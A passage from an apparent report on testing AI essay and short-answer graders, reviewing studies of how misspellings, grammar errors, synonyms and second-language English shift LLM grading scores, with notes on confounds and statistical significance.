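| E | 95% | 71% | Fails the invariance test |
| F | 12% | 2% | Fails the sensitivity test |

With only a sensitivity test, Grader E would have come out on top.

### What studies of real graders found

Content scoring usually ignored spelling and grammar even before language models took over, according to *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (Horbach and Zesch, 2019). *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance* (Horbach, Ding and Zesch, 2017) examined the spelling errors in a well-known set of students' short answers and found that scoring methods using short sequences of both words and letters coped with the number of errors in those answers.

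In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested how spelling errors affect a grader they had built with GPT-5 models for a test of personal and professional skills, in which students say how they would handle a situation. They made random letter edits in 545 responses, at rates from 5% to 50% of characters. On a five-point scale, the average score fell from 3.11 with the original text to 2.98 at a rate of 30% and 2.24 at 40%. At 30%, more than four fifths of five-letter words contain an error, so this grader should have little trouble with ordinary misspelling.

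The design comes close to isolating spelling, although some edits also removed the spaces between words. Walsh and Ivan don't report rerunning the original responses. At a rate of 10%, the average score rose by 0.10 points, more than it fell at 5% or 20%, so differences of this size may have nothing to do with spelling.

Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, was less steady when Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had it mark short science answers in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. Typing errors reduced its agreement with human marks, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. Typing errors were tested separately, so that drop is due to spelling. The synonym result is harder to interpret because the replacement could also change an answer's meaning or break its grammar, as Deng and colleagues found in two answers that the model rejected but that were correct according to the answer key.

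No comparable study of grading isolates a single feature of grammar. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three altered versions of each answer. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to ignore grammar, spelling and style when grading. The "grammar errors" versions of the essays still scored lower than the originals, by 0.60 points out of 10 with Llama and 0.30 with Qwen. In mathematics, Llama's average didn't change.

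But this version combined misspellings, punctuation errors, missing articles and wrong verb endings, so any of them could have caused the loss. Informal language caused a larger loss, 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, which a ministry would miss if it tested only grammar.

*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ministry's test. The researchers wrote 40 correct and 20 incorrect short answers, each in Standard American English and in a version with features of second-language English. Three small open models marked them under three wordings of the instructions, all of which told the models to ignore grammar. The researchers took the majority verdict. One Qwen model accepted all 40 correct answers in standard English but rejected two in the second-language version. The other two models accepted every correct answer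 in both versions, but one of them, a Mistral model, also accepted 6 of the 20 incorrect answers in standard English.

The second-language versions changed articles, verb agreement, tense, prepositions, plurals and word order together, and there was no control with misspellings instead. So the result can't be attributed to verb endings, or even to grammar rather than damaged text in general.

It is also a real example of an open verdict, because two flips in the same direction have a p-value of 0.5, and two rejections out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%. Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in verdicts isn't significant. They put more weight on the Qwen model's average confidence that the correct answers were correct, which fell from 99.3% to 93.9% (p = 0.043).

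The exact rate matters for their main argument, which concerns tutoring software that chooses each exercise based on the student's earlier results. If the grader wrongly rejects a student's answers, the software sets easier work, and the student learns less. In their simulation, students get stuck this way once the grader rejects more than about 4% of their correct answers because of their English. The Qwen model's measured rate was 5%, but the interval extends below 4%. If the rate stayed at 5%, showing that it is above 4% would take about 1,800 correct answers instead of 40.
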